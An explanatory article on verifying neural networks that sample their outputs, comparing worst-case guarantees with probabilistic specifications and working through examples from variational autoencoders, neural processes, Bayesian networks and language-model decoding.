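# Worst-case guarantees and probabilistic specifications for neural networks that sample their outputs

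## What a guarantee about a neural network says, and where randomness enters

Neural network verification means proving mathematically that a trained network obeys a stated rule. A neural network is a function that takes a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph, and returns another list, such as a score for each thing the photograph might show. Testing checks the network's outputs for some inputs, while a proof covers every input in a chosen set. The strictest kind of proof is a worst-case guarantee, which establishes that the network obeys the rule for every allowed input and every possible value of any random numbers it draws while computing its output. Most verification research has dealt with networks that draw no random numbers, but many widely used models do draw them, and researchers disagree about what a guarantee for such a model should look like.

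Neural network verification checks whether a network satisfies a specification, which is a precise statement that for any input that meets one condition, the network produces an output that meets another. It does not prove a network correct outright because, as Albarghouthi points out in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021), nobody can define mathematically what it is to recognise a cat.

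The most studied specification is local robustness. For example, the original input might be an image of a handwritten 7 with 784 pixels, each with a brightness from 0 (black) to 1 (white). The allowed inputs are all images in which no pixel differs from the original by more than 0.1. The network must give all of them the same label as the original, so any allowed image with a different label is a counterexample. The guarantee is local because it covers only images close to this one. It also doesn't show that the label is correct. If the network labels the original as a 1, a proof of robustness shows that it labels every other allowed image as a 1 too.

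Other specifications do not involve small disturbances. A well-known family of test networks advises aircraft on how to avoid collisions by scoring each possible manoeuvre and choosing the one with the lowest score. One specification covers every situation in which the other aircraft is at least 55,947 feet away and flying far more slowly than the aircraft being advised. It requires the score for "do nothing" to stay below 1,500. Choosing these numbers requires knowledge of aviation. Albarghouthi is among the researchers who think writing a specification is harder than proving that a network meets it.

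### How the proofs work

The simplest method computes bounds on each layer's values from the bounds on the previous layer's. Suppose a small network computes 2a + b and then replaces any negative result with zero, an operation called ReLU that is found in most networks that verifiers handle. If a lies between 0 and 1 and b between 2 and 3, then 2a + b lies between 2 and 5, and so does the output. These few sums bound the output for infinitely many inputs. For an image classifier, the method produces a range for each label's score, and the proof succeeds if the lower bound for the correct label is above the upper bound for every other label.

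Tracking only ranges loses information. Albarghouthi gives the example of a network that adds x to −x, so its output is always 0. When x lies between 0 and 1, the method records only that one term lies between 0 and 1 and the other between −1 and 0, so it computes an output range of −1 to 1. That range is a sound bound, meaning a computed limit that the true value provably never crosses. But it is too loose to prove that the network obeys a rule requiring the output to stay below 0.6, even though the network does obey it.

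The same vocabulary applies to verifiers, the programs that do the proving. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) defines a verifier as sound if every property it reports as true is true, and complete if it reports every true property as true. A sound but incomplete verifier must sometimes return "unknown". A correct bound can also be vacuous, meaning that it gives no information about the particular network. For example, classifiers often end with a step that turns scores into probabilities. A verifier that bounds a label's probability between 0 and 1 is then correct, but the same bound holds for every such classifier.

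Completeness requires some form of exhaustive search. Each ReLU is either on, passing its input through unchanged, or off, returning zero. Once every ReLU is fixed as on or off, the network reduces to a linear formula that is easy to check. Early complete verifiers used general-purpose solvers to enumerate these on-off patterns, according to *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification* (2026). Each collision-avoidance network has 300 neurons, which allows up to 2³⁰⁰ patterns, a 91-digit number. Good solvers skip most of them, but the problem is NP-hard, as *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) notes, so no known method is fast on every case.

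Current tools combine the two ideas in a procedure called branch and bound. They start with bounds that are quick to compute, and where these are too loose, they split the problem and bound each piece separately. A split can divide the set of inputs or fix one neuron as on or off, as *Closing the Loop* (2026) describes. In the example of x and −x, cutting the inputs at 0.5 gives a range from −0.5 to 0.5 on each half, which proves that the output stays below 0.6.

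An annual competition gives some measure of what verification tools can do. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report that the winning tool, a branch-and-bound verifier named α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, 1,982 with a proof and 1,182 with a counterexample. The largest network had 138 million parameters. But entrants vote on which problems count, so this share is not a success rate for networks in general. One group of problems uses vision transformers, which are image networks related to language models. The proposers shrank its two networks to two and three layers, with fewer than 80,000 parameters each, because such networks are hard to verify.

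The competition report also shows how much accuracy drops when a robustness guarantee is required. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs, one network trained to be verifiable labelled 83.5% of test images correctly. For 66.0% of the test images, α,β-CROWN could also prove that no change of up to 2/255 per pixel would alter the correct label. A second network of the same design labelled 57.2% correctly, and 35.5% with proof for changes of up to 8/255. Some of the correctly labelled images without a proof had real counterexamples, and on others the verifier reached its 1,000-second limit (6.6% of the images for the first network, 1.3% for the second).

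### Where models draw random numbers

Everything so far assumes that a network returns the same output whenever it receives the same input. Several common kinds of model do not.

*Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes* (Kingma and Welling, 2013) introduced the variational autoencoder, which generates an image by drawing a vector of random numbers, called a latent variable, from a Gaussian distribution and feeding it through a decoder network. *Neural Processes* (Garnelo, Schwarz and colleagues, 2018) introduced the neural process, which estimates an unknown curve from a few known points. It also draws a latent variable, and a single draw determines the whole curve.

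*Monte Carlo DropBlock for Modelling Uncertainty in Object Detection* (2021) explains that a Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over its weights and predicts by drawing several sets of weights and averaging the results. Dropout switches off neurons at random, normally only during training, but some engineers leave it on at test time to see how much the outputs vary. *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation* (Gal and Ghahramani, 2015) provides the basis for this practice by arguing that training with dropout amounts to approximate Bayesian inference. A language model generates text autoregressively: it computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), draws a token, appends it to the text and repeats, so each draw changes the probabilities for all later tokens.

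Randomness can also enter unintentionally. Computers round their arithmetic, so the result of a long sum depends slightly on the order of the additions, and parallel hardware may change that order from one run to the next. Szász and colleagues prove that a verifier can be sound for a network as a mathematical formula and still fail to bound what the deployed program returns. They also deliberately built networks that behave differently when they detect a particular hardware environment, and these misled every verifier they tested.

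The output of each of these models can be written as f(x, z), the notation Dvijotham, Garnelo and colleagues (2018) use in *Verification of deep probabilistic models*. Here x is the conditioning input, which the user supplies (an image, a sentence or a prompt), and z is what the model draws at random. Dvijotham and colleagues take z to be standard normal, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 in each coordinate. This loses no generality for Gaussian latent variables, since a variable with mean μ and standard deviation σ is just μ + σz. For a language model, z can be a list of random numbers, one per token, but f then jumps from one text to another instead of varying smoothly.

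Once z is fixed, f is a deterministic function of x, as *The Neural Process Family* (2022) notes for neural processes. An existing verifier can therefore treat z as another input. One benchmark in the 2026 competition does this with networks that take a requested distance and four random numbers and generate a road image with a vehicle at that distance. A second network then estimates the distance from the image. The verifier must prove that the estimate stays close to the requested distance whenever that distance and the four random numbers lie within small ranges. A successful proof covers only the random draws within their range.

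### The three parts of a specification

For a model that samples, a complete specification has three parts:

- **Inputs.** The property may have to hold for every input in a set, or for inputs drawn from a stated distribution.
- **Random draws.** It may have to hold for every value that the model could draw, or only with high probability. In the second case someone must choose the allowed failure probability, written ε: the largest probability of breaking the rule that the specification still accepts.
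- **Property.** This is the condition on the output itself, such as an unchanged label or a number below a limit.

The specifications in the table differ mainly in the first two parts.

| Specification | Inputs | Random draws | Property |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Local robustness | every image close to a given one | none | same label |
| Probabilistic robustness | an image perturbed at random, from a stated distribution | none | correct label, with a stated probability |
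| Road-image benchmark in Ladner and colleagues | every distance in a small range | every value in a small range | estimated distance close to the requested one |
| Deployed robustness in Szász and colleagues | every image close to a given one | every result that has a probability above zero | same label |
| Boundedness in Dvijotham and colleagues | every input in a set | all but a share of at most ε | output below a limit |

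These parts describe the claim, not how it is established. A verifier may compute a sound bound on a probability, or someone may run the model on many random samples and derive a statistical certificate, which is a bound that is correct with a stated confidence, such as 95%. Two tools in the 2026 competition, NNV and n2v, offer sampling-based guarantees alongside ordinary proofs, and NNV's developers say theirs scales better to large networks. A figure like "99%" can refer to the share of the model's draws that obey the rule or to the confidence in the certificate, and a high value of one does not make up for a low value of the other.

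For example, let f(x, z) = x + 0.1z, where the conditioning input x lies between 0 and 1 and the latent variable z is standard normal. The specification is that the output stays below 1.3. At x = 0.5, about two-thirds of the outputs fall between 0.4 and 0.6.

Suppose the property to be guaranteed is the rule, and it must hold for every x from 0 to 1. The guarantee must also specify how to treat z. If z must stay between −2 and 2, as in the road-image benchmark, the layer-by-layer method shows that 0.1z lies between −0.2 and 0.2 and the output lies between −0.2 and 1.2, so the rule holds for those draws, which make up about 95% of the total. If z may take any value, the rule fails at every x, because a normal variable has no largest value. If the rule need only hold with high probability, the answer depends on the choice of ε.

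## The argument that worst-case guarantees say too little about models that sample

A Gaussian variable has no largest or smallest value. Dvijotham and colleagues point out that a model with Gaussian latent variables can produce garbage when those variables take extreme values, though this is unlikely. They expect worst-case verification over both inputs and random draws to give "meaningless or trivial" results. They propose keeping the worst case over conditioning inputs and dropping it only for the latent variable.

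In the example of f(x, z) = x + 0.1z, the output must stay below 1.3. The hardest input is x = 1, where the output breaks this limit only if z is 3 or more, which has a probability of 0.00135, or about one draw in 740. At x = 0.5, z would have to reach 8, which has a probability of about 6 × 10⁻¹⁶. A much noisier model, x + 0.5z, breaks the limit at x = 1 whenever z is at least 0.6, which happens in 27% of draws. At that input, the second model fails about 200 times as often as the first. Yet a worst-case guarantee is false for both, because some value of z pushes each model's output past 1.3, and it would still be false if the limit were 100.

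This argument applies only when extreme values of z carry through to the output. If a network's last step maps every result to the range from 0 to 1, the guarantee "the output never exceeds 1" holds trivially for every z. An engineer could also use a few ReLUs to make the first layer clip z to a fixed range, and then a worst-case guarantee could be both true and informative. Training alone does not ensure that such a guarantee holds, because extreme values of z almost never occur during training.

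Computers do not draw from a true Gaussian. The widely used Box–Muller method, when given 32-bit random numbers, never returns a value above about 6.7. The output therefore has a worst case, but in the example it is about 1.67, which still breaks the rule. This worst case would also change with a different random number generator.

### Why a language model can write anything

Language models have no Gaussian latent variable, but the same problem arises from how they choose tokens. The network gives each token v in its vocabulary a score y(v), and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, write it as

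P(v) = exp(y(v)/T) / Σ exp(y(u)/T),

where the sum runs over all tokens u. T is the temperature. At T = 1 the sampler uses the model's own probabilities, and lower values favour the likeliest tokens. The exponential of any finite number is positive, so every token has a positive probability at every step. The probability of a whole text is the product of these, so it is positive too.

It follows that at temperature 1, if nothing removes unlikely tokens, the model can produce any finite string that fits within its length limit. "The model never outputs X" is therefore false, and one can know this without examining the model. A lower temperature does not change the conclusion unless it reaches zero. A token that is a million times less likely than the top token at T = 1 is ten billion times less likely at T = 0.6, but it is still possible. (In practice, rounding can turn an extremely small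 probability into zero, but which tokens this affects depends on the number format.)

Kuchnik, Smith and Amvrosiadis (2022), in *Validating Large Language Models with ReLM*, express this point in terms of formal languages. Their tool, ReLM, searches a model's possible outputs for strings that match a pattern. One natural definition of a model's language is the set of strings the model has any chance of emitting with the chosen decoding method. They note that with plain sampling, this set contains nearly all possible strings.

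Better training does not remove the problem. Hewitt, Manning and Liang (2022) explain in *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing* that the training penalty for a word that occurs is −log of the probability the model gave it. This penalty goes to infinity as the probability goes to zero, so training favours giving every word at least a little probability. They therefore treat a language model as a mixture of the true distribution of text and a nearly uniform one.

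Suppose a court wants to know whether a model can reproduce a passage from a copyrighted book. Under plain sampling every model can, even one that was never trained on the book, but some models are far more likely to do so than others. If a model gives each of the passage's 50 tokens a probability of 0.1, the whole passage has a probability of 10⁻⁵⁰. At 0.9 per token, the probability is about 0.005, or one attempt in 200. According to *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025), probabilities that high for a long piece of training data almost always mean that the model has memorised it. Someone must still decide how high a probability counts as extraction. Even a low probability can matter, because a deployed model may process billions of requests (Jones, Tong and colleagues, *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, 2025).

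The same difficulty arises in *A Theory of Unsupervised Translation Motivated by Understanding Animal Communication* (2022), which studies translation without example translations. The paper treats a candidate translator as plausible if it rarely produces text to which a language model assigns zero probability, then takes the largest error among the plausible candidates. But if the language model gives every string a nonzero probability, every candidate is plausible, and the largest error becomes "too large to be meaningful". The paper therefore sets a small positive threshold and also counts text with a probability below it as implausible.

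A similar point applies to inputs. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (Suzuki, He and colleagues, 2025) shows that a model can inevitably fail on infinitely many inputs while the probability of encountering one of them is arbitrarily small.

### False guarantees and loose ones

People who object to worst-case guarantees for these models often conflate two complaints. The first is that the guarantee is false because the randomness has no limit. The second is that the guarantee is true but loose because it treats limited randomness as if an opponent had chosen it.

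Which complaint applies depends on the model. Berrada, Dathathri and colleagues (2021), in *Make Sure You're Unsure*, develop a verification method that assumes every layer's output stays within known limits. They acknowledge that this assumption fails for a Bayesian neural network with Gaussian weights, where limits can hold only with high probability. With dropout, a worst case always exists, because a network has only finitely many patterns of neurons to switch off.

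Suppose 100 neurons each add 0.01 to a network's output, and dropout switches each one off with probability 0.5. The output can never exceed 1, so a worst-case guarantee with that limit is true. But the output averages 0.5 and reaches 0.7 in only about 4 runs out of 100,000. It reaches 1 only if all 100 neurons stay on, which has a probability of about one in 10³⁰.

The looseness is easiest to measure when the specification concerns an average. Let X be a random quantity between 0 and 1 with a mean of 0.5, and suppose we need an upper bound on the expected value of exp(−X). As x rises from 0 to 1, exp(−x) falls from 1 to 0.368. If we use only the range of X, we have to allow for X always being 0, so the bound is 1.

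The mean gives a better one. The curve of exp(−x) bends upward, so between 0 and 1 it lies on or below the straight line that joins its endpoints:

exp(−x) ≤ 1 − 0.632x.

Averaging both sides, with 0.5 as the average of X, gives a bound of 1 − 0.316 = 0.684. These facts allow no better bound, since an X that is 0 half the time and 1 the other half reaches it exactly. If the specification requires the expected value to stay below 0.7, we can prove it using the mean of X but not from the range alone.

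Both numbers are sound bounds. The first is computed from the worst value of X, and the second from the worst distribution of X with the right mean. Splitting the range into smaller pieces, which helped with the network that adds x to −x, does not help here, because X = 0 is possible and exp(−0) is 1. The worst-case calculation does not account for how often X is that small.

Berrada and colleagues use a similar example and call the bound of 1 "over-pessimistic". Their X comes from a normal distribution centred at 1 that is cut off below 0 and above 1, and they get a bound of 0.37. That figure is too low because they take the mean of X to be 1, but cutting off the distribution moves the mean to 0.54. The exact expected value is 0.607, so their criticism that 1 is far too high still holds.

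A verifier that uses more information about the distribution can tighten a loose guarantee, but no verifier can help if the guarantee is false. In that case, someone has to change either the specification or how the model samples.

### Changing the sampler

Several techniques, some already standard practice, make worst-case claims meaningful again by altering the sampler to rule out unlikely draws. The resulting guarantee applies to the altered sampler, and each alteration has drawbacks.

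The simplest option for Gaussian latent variables is to confine z to a box. If the sampler in the example redraws z whenever it falls outside −2 to 2, the rule holds for every draw. The sampler has to repeat about one draw in 22, and the standard deviation of the noise shrinks by 12%, so the model's outputs vary less than they did in training. But if there are 100 latent variables and each must lie between −2 and 2, the sampler keeps fewer than 1% of its original draws. Keeping 95% of them requires a box from about −3.5 to 3.5, and the worst point in a larger box is worse. Dvijotham and colleagues instead leave the sampler unchanged, verify only the box, and add the probability of draws outside it to the bound on the probability of failure.

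For a language model, the most drastic change is greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely token. Apart from rounding effects, the output is then a fixed function of the prompt, so "never outputs X" could be true. But greedy decoding can make the text worse. The developers of Qwen, a family of open-weight models, warn against using it when Qwen3 reasons before answering, because it can lead to poorer performance and endless repetition. Google's *Gemini 3 Developer Guide* strongly recommends a temperature of 1.0 and mentions looping as a risk of lower settings.

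Users of hosted models may be unable to change the sampler, leaving that choice to the provider. Google ignores any temperature, top-k or top-p setting that developers send to Gemini 3.6 Flash, and plans to return an error for these settings in future models. Claude 5 Sonnet also ignores them, according to OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide*.

A guarantee for greedy decoding can also mislead people about a model that samples in another way. Hayes and colleagues gave the language model Pythia 12B the first 50 tokens of a training text and checked whether it would continue with the next 50. With greedy decoding, the first 36 tokens matched, but the model ranked the correct 37th token second, so the output diverged there and did not return to the training text. The text was therefore not extractable by the usual test, and a guarantee that greedy decoding never reproduces it would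 have been true. Yet when the sampler drew from the 40 most likely tokens at each step, it reproduced all 50 tokens with a probability of 16.2%, so a user would need about six attempts on average.

That second sampler used top-k truncation, which keeps the k most likely tokens at each step, sets the probabilities of the rest to zero and rescales those that remain. Top-p truncation keeps the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. Both methods make some strings impossible. *Replicating ReLM Results* (2025) illustrates this with a graph of possible texts in which a limit of k = 2 cuts off some paths. Truncation is common. The recommended settings for Qwen's reasoning mode are k = 20 and p = 0.95, so the claim that the model can write anything is false for a Qwen model run with those settings.

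Top-k truncation with k = 20 still allows up to 10¹³⁰ different texts of 100 tokens, and a forbidden string is possible if even one of them contains it. Truncation also discards good text. Hewitt and colleagues found that GPT-2 large gives "Trump" a probability of 0.96 when a document starts with "Donald", so top-p with p = 0.95 removes every other continuation. But they also report that truncation improves long samples compared with plain sampling, so for some models it is worth using even when no guarantee is needed.

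Truncation is meant to keep text plausible, but plausible text can still break a rule. *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2023) gives a method for proving that a token has a nonzero probability in the true distribution of text. A sampler restricted to such tokens would avoid nonsense, but it could still produce insults and insecure code, because people write those too.

In *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs*, Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025) describe an exact check of a truncated sampler. Their tool, LLMchecker, takes one prompt and builds a tree of every text that the truncated sampler could write. At each step it keeps the most likely tokens until their combined probability reaches a threshold α or there are k of them. A computed probability of zero for an unwanted event would prove that the truncated sampler never produces it.

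In one test, they gave Mistral-7B the words "The player won because", with α = 0.8 and k = 15, and measured how often the text leaned towards male terms. The probability was 0.0365. For only five new tokens, the tree had about 255,000 states and the analysis took about 13 hours. Their longest outputs, under tighter limits, had ten tokens.

A result of zero from this tool would leave much of the original model unexamined. At α = 0.8, five steps may retain as little as 0.8⁵, or 33%, of the original probability, and less where the limit of 15 tokens applies first. Gross and colleagues send the discarded share to a separate end state instead of rescaling the probabilities that remain. Their figures are therefore still probabilities under the original model, but the tool establishes nothing about that end state, which can hold two-thirds of the probability or more.

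Decoding can also follow a grammar, a set of formal rules for valid strings. At each step the sampler removes every token that could not lead to a valid output, so if it runs to completion the result is always valid, for example well-formed JSON. This worst-case guarantee is useful for software that must read the output, but it holds even for a model with random weights, so it gives no information about the model. It also covers only what a grammar can express, such as the format of a date but not whether the date is correct.

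The constraint can also distort the choice among valid outputs. Suppose only "red wine" and "white wine" are valid. The model starts with "red" 90% of the time and follows it with "wine" 1% of the time. It starts with "white" the other 10% of the time and follows it with "wine" 90% of the time. Without constraints, 91% of its valid outputs are "white wine". A sampler that only blocks invalid tokens one step at a time still starts with "red" 90% of the time and then has to add "wine", so 90% of its outputs are "red wine".

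Generating freely and rejecting invalid outputs would preserve the correct proportions, but here it would discard 90% of the texts. It would also cut the probability of starting with "red" from 90% to 9%. *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings* (2025) warns of this kind of shift when a model must split text into tokens in the standard way. Enforcing that constraint exactly may dramatically change the probabilities of individual next tokens.

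How much this matters depends on how often the model already follows the rule. If it does so with probability 0.97, discarding the other outputs changes the probability of any event by at most 0.03. GPT-2 is close to this example, since Kuchnik and colleagues found that roughly 3% of its unprompted samples depart from the standard way of splitting text. A worst-case guarantee of this kind therefore changes little when the model almost never breaks the rule, but replaces much of what the model would have written when violations are common.

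Finally, an altered sampler protects people only where it is in use. A company that hosts its model can enforce truncation or a grammar on every request, but anyone who downloads an open-weight model can switch them off. In *BEAVER*, Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues (2025) give this as a reason to verify the model's own distribution at temperature 1. Every string is possible under that distribution, and they bound the probability that a response obeys the rule.

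## Every input, with high probability over the model's own sampling

The specification that Dvijotham and colleagues propose for models with a latent variable reads

P(c·f(x, z) + d ≥ 0) ≤ ε for every x in X.

X is a set of conditioning inputs, the probability is over z alone, and the fixed numbers c and d define what counts as a failure. In the example f(x, z) = x + 0.1z, setting c = 1 and d = −1.3 makes any output of 1.3 or more a failure. The specification applies to every x in X, regardless of how often each occurs, so it also covers the case where someone deliberately picks the worst x, provided they cannot see or influence z.

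Each specification of this form contains one linear inequality. If the output is a list of numbers, c can weight them, for example to compare the scores of two labels. The inequality can also compare outputs at different inputs under the same draw, which is how the 2018 paper expresses that a curve rises or is convex. A rule made of several inequalities needs a bound on the failure probability of each, and the sum of these bounds holds for the whole rule. For example, a classifier with ten labels keeps its label as long as nine score differences stay positive. If each has at most a 0.001 probability of failing to stay positive, the label changes with probability at most 0.009.

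Such a statement is hard to prove because X usually contains infinitely many inputs, and the failure probability at each one is an integral over z with no practical exact formula. Sampling many values of z can estimate the integral at one input, but this does not give a sound bound for all inputs in X.

### Deriving the bound

The derivation first confines z to a box, in which each latent variable lies between α and β. With both x and z inside known ranges, the layer-by-layer method gives a range for every neuron. These ranges are often too crude. In the example, a box from −3.5 to 3.5 allows outputs up to 1.35, which is above the limit, although almost no draw in the box produces an output that high. Dvijotham and colleagues therefore look for an upper bound that still depends on z.

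The bound comes from the Lagrangian dual, a standard tool of optimisation. In a network, an equation ties each layer's values to those of the layer before. The dual drops these equations. For each one, it adds a term to the quantity being maximised, equal to a multiplier times the amount by which the equation fails to hold. An actual run of the network satisfies every equation, so the added terms are zero. The maximum of the relaxed problem is therefore at least as large as any value the network can produce, whatever the multipliers. The relaxed problem is easy to solve because it splits into a separate maximisation for each neuron over that neuron's range.

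The latent variable enters the network only through the first layer's equation, and only linearly. The result therefore has the form G(z) = g + w·z, where the multipliers determine the number g and the coefficients w, and

c·f(x, z) + d ≤ G(z) for every x in X and every z in the box.

A linear function of independent standard normal variables is itself normal. G(z) has mean g and standard deviation ‖w‖, the length of the vector w, so the probability that it reaches zero is a Gaussian tail. Outside the box the inequality may not hold, so the derivation counts every draw there as a failure. Adding the two probabilities gives the theorem:

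P(c·f(x, z) + d ≥ 0) ≤ ½ erfc(−g / (√2 ‖w‖)) + P(z outside the box).

Here erfc is the complementary error function, and ½ erfc(t/√2) is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds t.

The example has no hidden layer, so there is nothing to relax. The largest allowed x is 1, which gives G(z) = 0.1z − 0.3. G reaches zero at z = 3, so the tail probability is the 0.00135 found earlier. A box from −3.5 to 3.5 leaves out a probability of 0.00047, for a total of 0.0018. This total is slightly too high because it counts draws above 3.5 twice, but it is below ε = 0.01, so it proves the specification. With a box from −2 to 2, the probability outside is 0.0455 and the total is 0.047, which is too large to prove the specification even though it is still true.

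A wider box always helps here, because G does not depend on the box. In a network with ReLUs it does. Suppose the output is max(0, x + 0.1z). The true failure probability stays the same, since the ReLU changes only negative values. Write h for the value that enters the ReLU. With z between −3.5 and 3.5, h lies between −0.35 and 1.35, and the relaxed problem is to maximise

max(0, h) − 1.3 + λ(x + 0.1z − h)

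over x and h separately. With the multiplier λ = 1, the maximum is 0.05 + 0.1z, which is positive for 69% of draws. That bound is sound but useless. The best multiplier, λ = 0.794, gives −0.228 + 0.0794z, which reaches zero at z = 2.87. The total is then 0.0025, not far above the true 0.00135. A box from −6 to 6 leaves out almost no probability, but it widens the range of h so much that even the best multiplier gives only 0.03.

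The multipliers and the box therefore have to suit each other. The right-hand side of the theorem is differentiable in all of them, so Dvijotham and colleagues minimise it by gradient descent. The problem is not convex, so the search may not find the best values, but any values it reaches give a sound bound, though possibly a looser one.

As with a truncated sampler, more latent variables require a wider box. With 100 variables, even a box from −3.9 to 3.9 in each leaves out a probability of about 0.01, which uses up all of ε. The relaxation must also hold at the corners of that box, where all 100 variables are extreme at once, although the model almost never draws such a point.

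### A separate chance for each input, or one draw for all

In the specification, "for every x" is outside the probability. Moving it inside gives the stronger claim that, with probability at least 1 − ε, the model draws a z for which no input in X fails.

Suppose X contains 100 inputs and each fails on a separate 1% of draws. Each input then fails with probability 1%, so the specification holds for ε = 0.01. But the failures together cover all the draws, so whatever z the model draws, some input fails. In the running example the two claims are equivalent, because x = 1 is the hardest input for every z.

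Which claim matters depends on how people use the model. If it draws a new z for every request, a user who sends one input needs only the weaker, per-input claim, although the risk grows with repeated requests. If each request fails with probability 1%, the probability of at least one failure in 100 requests is 63%. If one draw serves many inputs, the stronger claim matters. For example, a statement about the shape of a curve from a neural process concerns many inputs under a single draw. The stronger claim also matters if an engineer draws one set of weights from a Bayesian neural network and ships the network with those weights, because an attacker can then search for an input on which they fail.

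In *Probabilistic Safety for Bayesian Neural Networks*, Wicker, Laurenti and colleagues (2020) chose the stronger claim, defining probabilistic safety as the probability, over the weights, that the network maps every input in a set T to an output in a safe set S. They note that this probability never exceeds the lowest per-input probability of a safe output, and cite the 2018 paper for a related measure. Berrada and colleagues object that a Bayesian network normally predicts by averaging over many draws of its weights, so they call the per-input form "less restrictive and more practical." The objection is fair for networks that average, but it does not apply to a network deployed with a single draw of its weights.

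The method of Dvijotham and colleagues bounds the probability that at least one input in X fails, which is a stronger guarantee than their specification requires. Their theorem bounds the failure probability at each x separately, but its proof uses the same function G for every x. If z lies in the box and G(z) is negative, then no input in X fails. Some input can therefore fail only when G(z) ≥ 0 or z is outside the box. The right-hand side of the theorem already bounds the probability of that event, so a single run of the method certifies the stronger guarantee too.

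This also limits what the method can prove. In the case of the 100 inputs, some input fails on every draw, so no choice of multipliers and box can bring the bound below 1, even though the specification with ε = 0.01 is true. The remedy is to divide X into smaller sets and run the method on each. The largest of the resulting bounds then holds for every input separately, and with 100 sets of one input each it could be as low as 0.01. Proving the stronger claim about all of X requires adding the bounds instead.

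### What the 2018 experiment certified

Dvijotham and colleagues tested the method on a neural process. They trained it on cumulative distribution functions of beta distributions, which rise from 0 to 1 as the input goes from 0 to 1. The decoder had three hidden layers of 64 ReLU neurons. At test time, they gave the model a few points from a curve outside the training set, and it predicted the rest.

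They fixed ε at 0.01 and considered target inputs in intervals 0.02 wide. For each interval, they searched for the smallest number a for which the method could prove that the output is at most a with probability at least 0.99. (In the running example, with x from 0 to 1, the smallest such a is about 1.23.) They found a lower limit b the same way. Both limits rose as the interval moved to the right, and they concluded that the limits generally conform to the properties of a cumulative distribution function.

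Limits that rise from one interval to the next don't guarantee that the curve itself rises. For example, if the limits are 0.2 and 0.4 on one interval and 0.3 and 0.5 on the next, a curve that falls from 0.38 to 0.32 across the two intervals stays within both. The paper formulates monotonicity as an inequality between the outputs at two inputs. Its method could have been applied to that inequality, but the paper reports no certificate for it.

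The limits also guarantee little about whole curves. Because of the shared function G, each limit holds for all inputs in its interval at once. Covering the range from 0 to 1 takes 50 intervals with two limits each, and the 100 failure probabilities of 0.01 add up to 1, a vacuous bound on the probability that a curve leaves the limits somewhere. The true probability may be far lower, since an unusual z probably violates many limits together, but these certificates do not establish that.

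The experiment shows that the method can give limits that are neither trivial nor obviously wrong for a small decoder. The paper doesn't give running times or the number of latent variables, so it is hard to tell from this experiment how the method scales.

### Collecting boxes of safe draws

Wicker and colleagues instead draw a set of weights at random, build a box around it, and keep the box if layer-by-layer bounds show that every network with weights in the box is safe for every input in T. After many repetitions, they merge overlapping boxes and add up the probabilities to get a lower bound on probabilistic safety. The bound has no Gaussian tail term, because a box counts only if every network in it is safe. The safe region can have any shape that boxes can fill, whereas Dvijotham and colleagues use one box and one linear boundary.

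Their first larger test was a network that advises aircraft when to climb or descend, with four inputs, nine possible outputs and one hidden layer of 512 neurons. Two properties required it to give a particular advisory throughout certain regions. Simple ranges gave lower bounds of 0.974 and 0.970 in about two minutes each. Linear bounds, which track how each neuron depends on the inputs and weights, raised these to 0.980 and 0.987 but took more than ten minutes. For two other properties, which ruled out an advisory in a region, both methods gave 0.9999.

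They also certified classifiers of handwritten digits. For a network with two hidden layers of 256 neurons, the lower bound exceeded 0.9 on more than half of 100 test images. With 512 neurons per layer, the bound was within 5% of an estimate from 500 sampled networks. These networks have many random quantities for a sound method to handle, but the input sets were tiny. In the two-layer tests, each pixel could change by at most 0.001. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, that is about a quarter of one step in an 8-bit image, so the set contains no other 8-bit image. The one-layer tests allowed changes of up to 0.025, or about six steps.

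The input sets may be small because the boxes are large. For a single box around the mean to hold 90% of the probability for a million independent weights, it must extend about 5.3 standard deviations either way for each weight. The network has to be safe for every combination of weights in the box, which leaves little room for the input to vary.

Later work kept the same idea but improved the search. *Adversarial Robustness Certification for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2023) also collects boxes of unsafe weights, whose total probability gives an upper bound to go with the lower one. In *Tight Verification of Probabilistic Robustness in Bayesian Neural Networks*, Batten, Hosseini and Lomuscio (2024) enlarge the boxes step by step, guided by the network's gradient. They report bounds up to 40% tighter than the previous best on standard image datasets.

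The same approach works for latent variables. *Certified Guidance for Planning with Deep Generative Models* (2025) searches the latent space for boxes in which every point provably leads to an output with the desired property, then restricts the sampler to those boxes. Their total probability is both a lower bound on how often the original model's outputs have the property and the share of the original draws that the restricted sampler keeps. Such a verifier therefore provides a probabilistic certificate for the original model and a worst-case guarantee for the restricted one.

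In *Support is All You Need for Certified VAE Training*, Xu, Banerjee and colleagues (2025) apply a latent box to whole variational autoencoders. The encoder takes an image and outputs the mean and standard deviation of the latent variables z, so changing the image changes the distribution of z. They first bound the means and standard deviations that the encoder can produce across all allowed images. They then choose a box that contains z with probability at least 1 − ε for every mean and standard deviation within those bounds, and bound the decoder's largest error on that box. For every allowed image, the error stays within this bound with probability at least 1 − ε.

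Here the order of the quantifiers changes the calculation. Suppose the allowed images move the mean of one latent variable between 0 and 10, with a standard deviation of 1. The interval from −1.645 to 11.645 contains at least 95% of the draws for each mean, because draws with mean 10 leave it only at the top and draws with mean 0 only at the bottom. But if all images share the same underlying noise, the draw for some image leaves the interval whenever the noise is above 1.645 or below −1.645, which happens 10% of the time. A 95% guarantee for all images at once would need a margin of 1.96. The method of Xu and colleagues uses the narrower margin, so it proves the guarantee for each image separately but not for all images at once.

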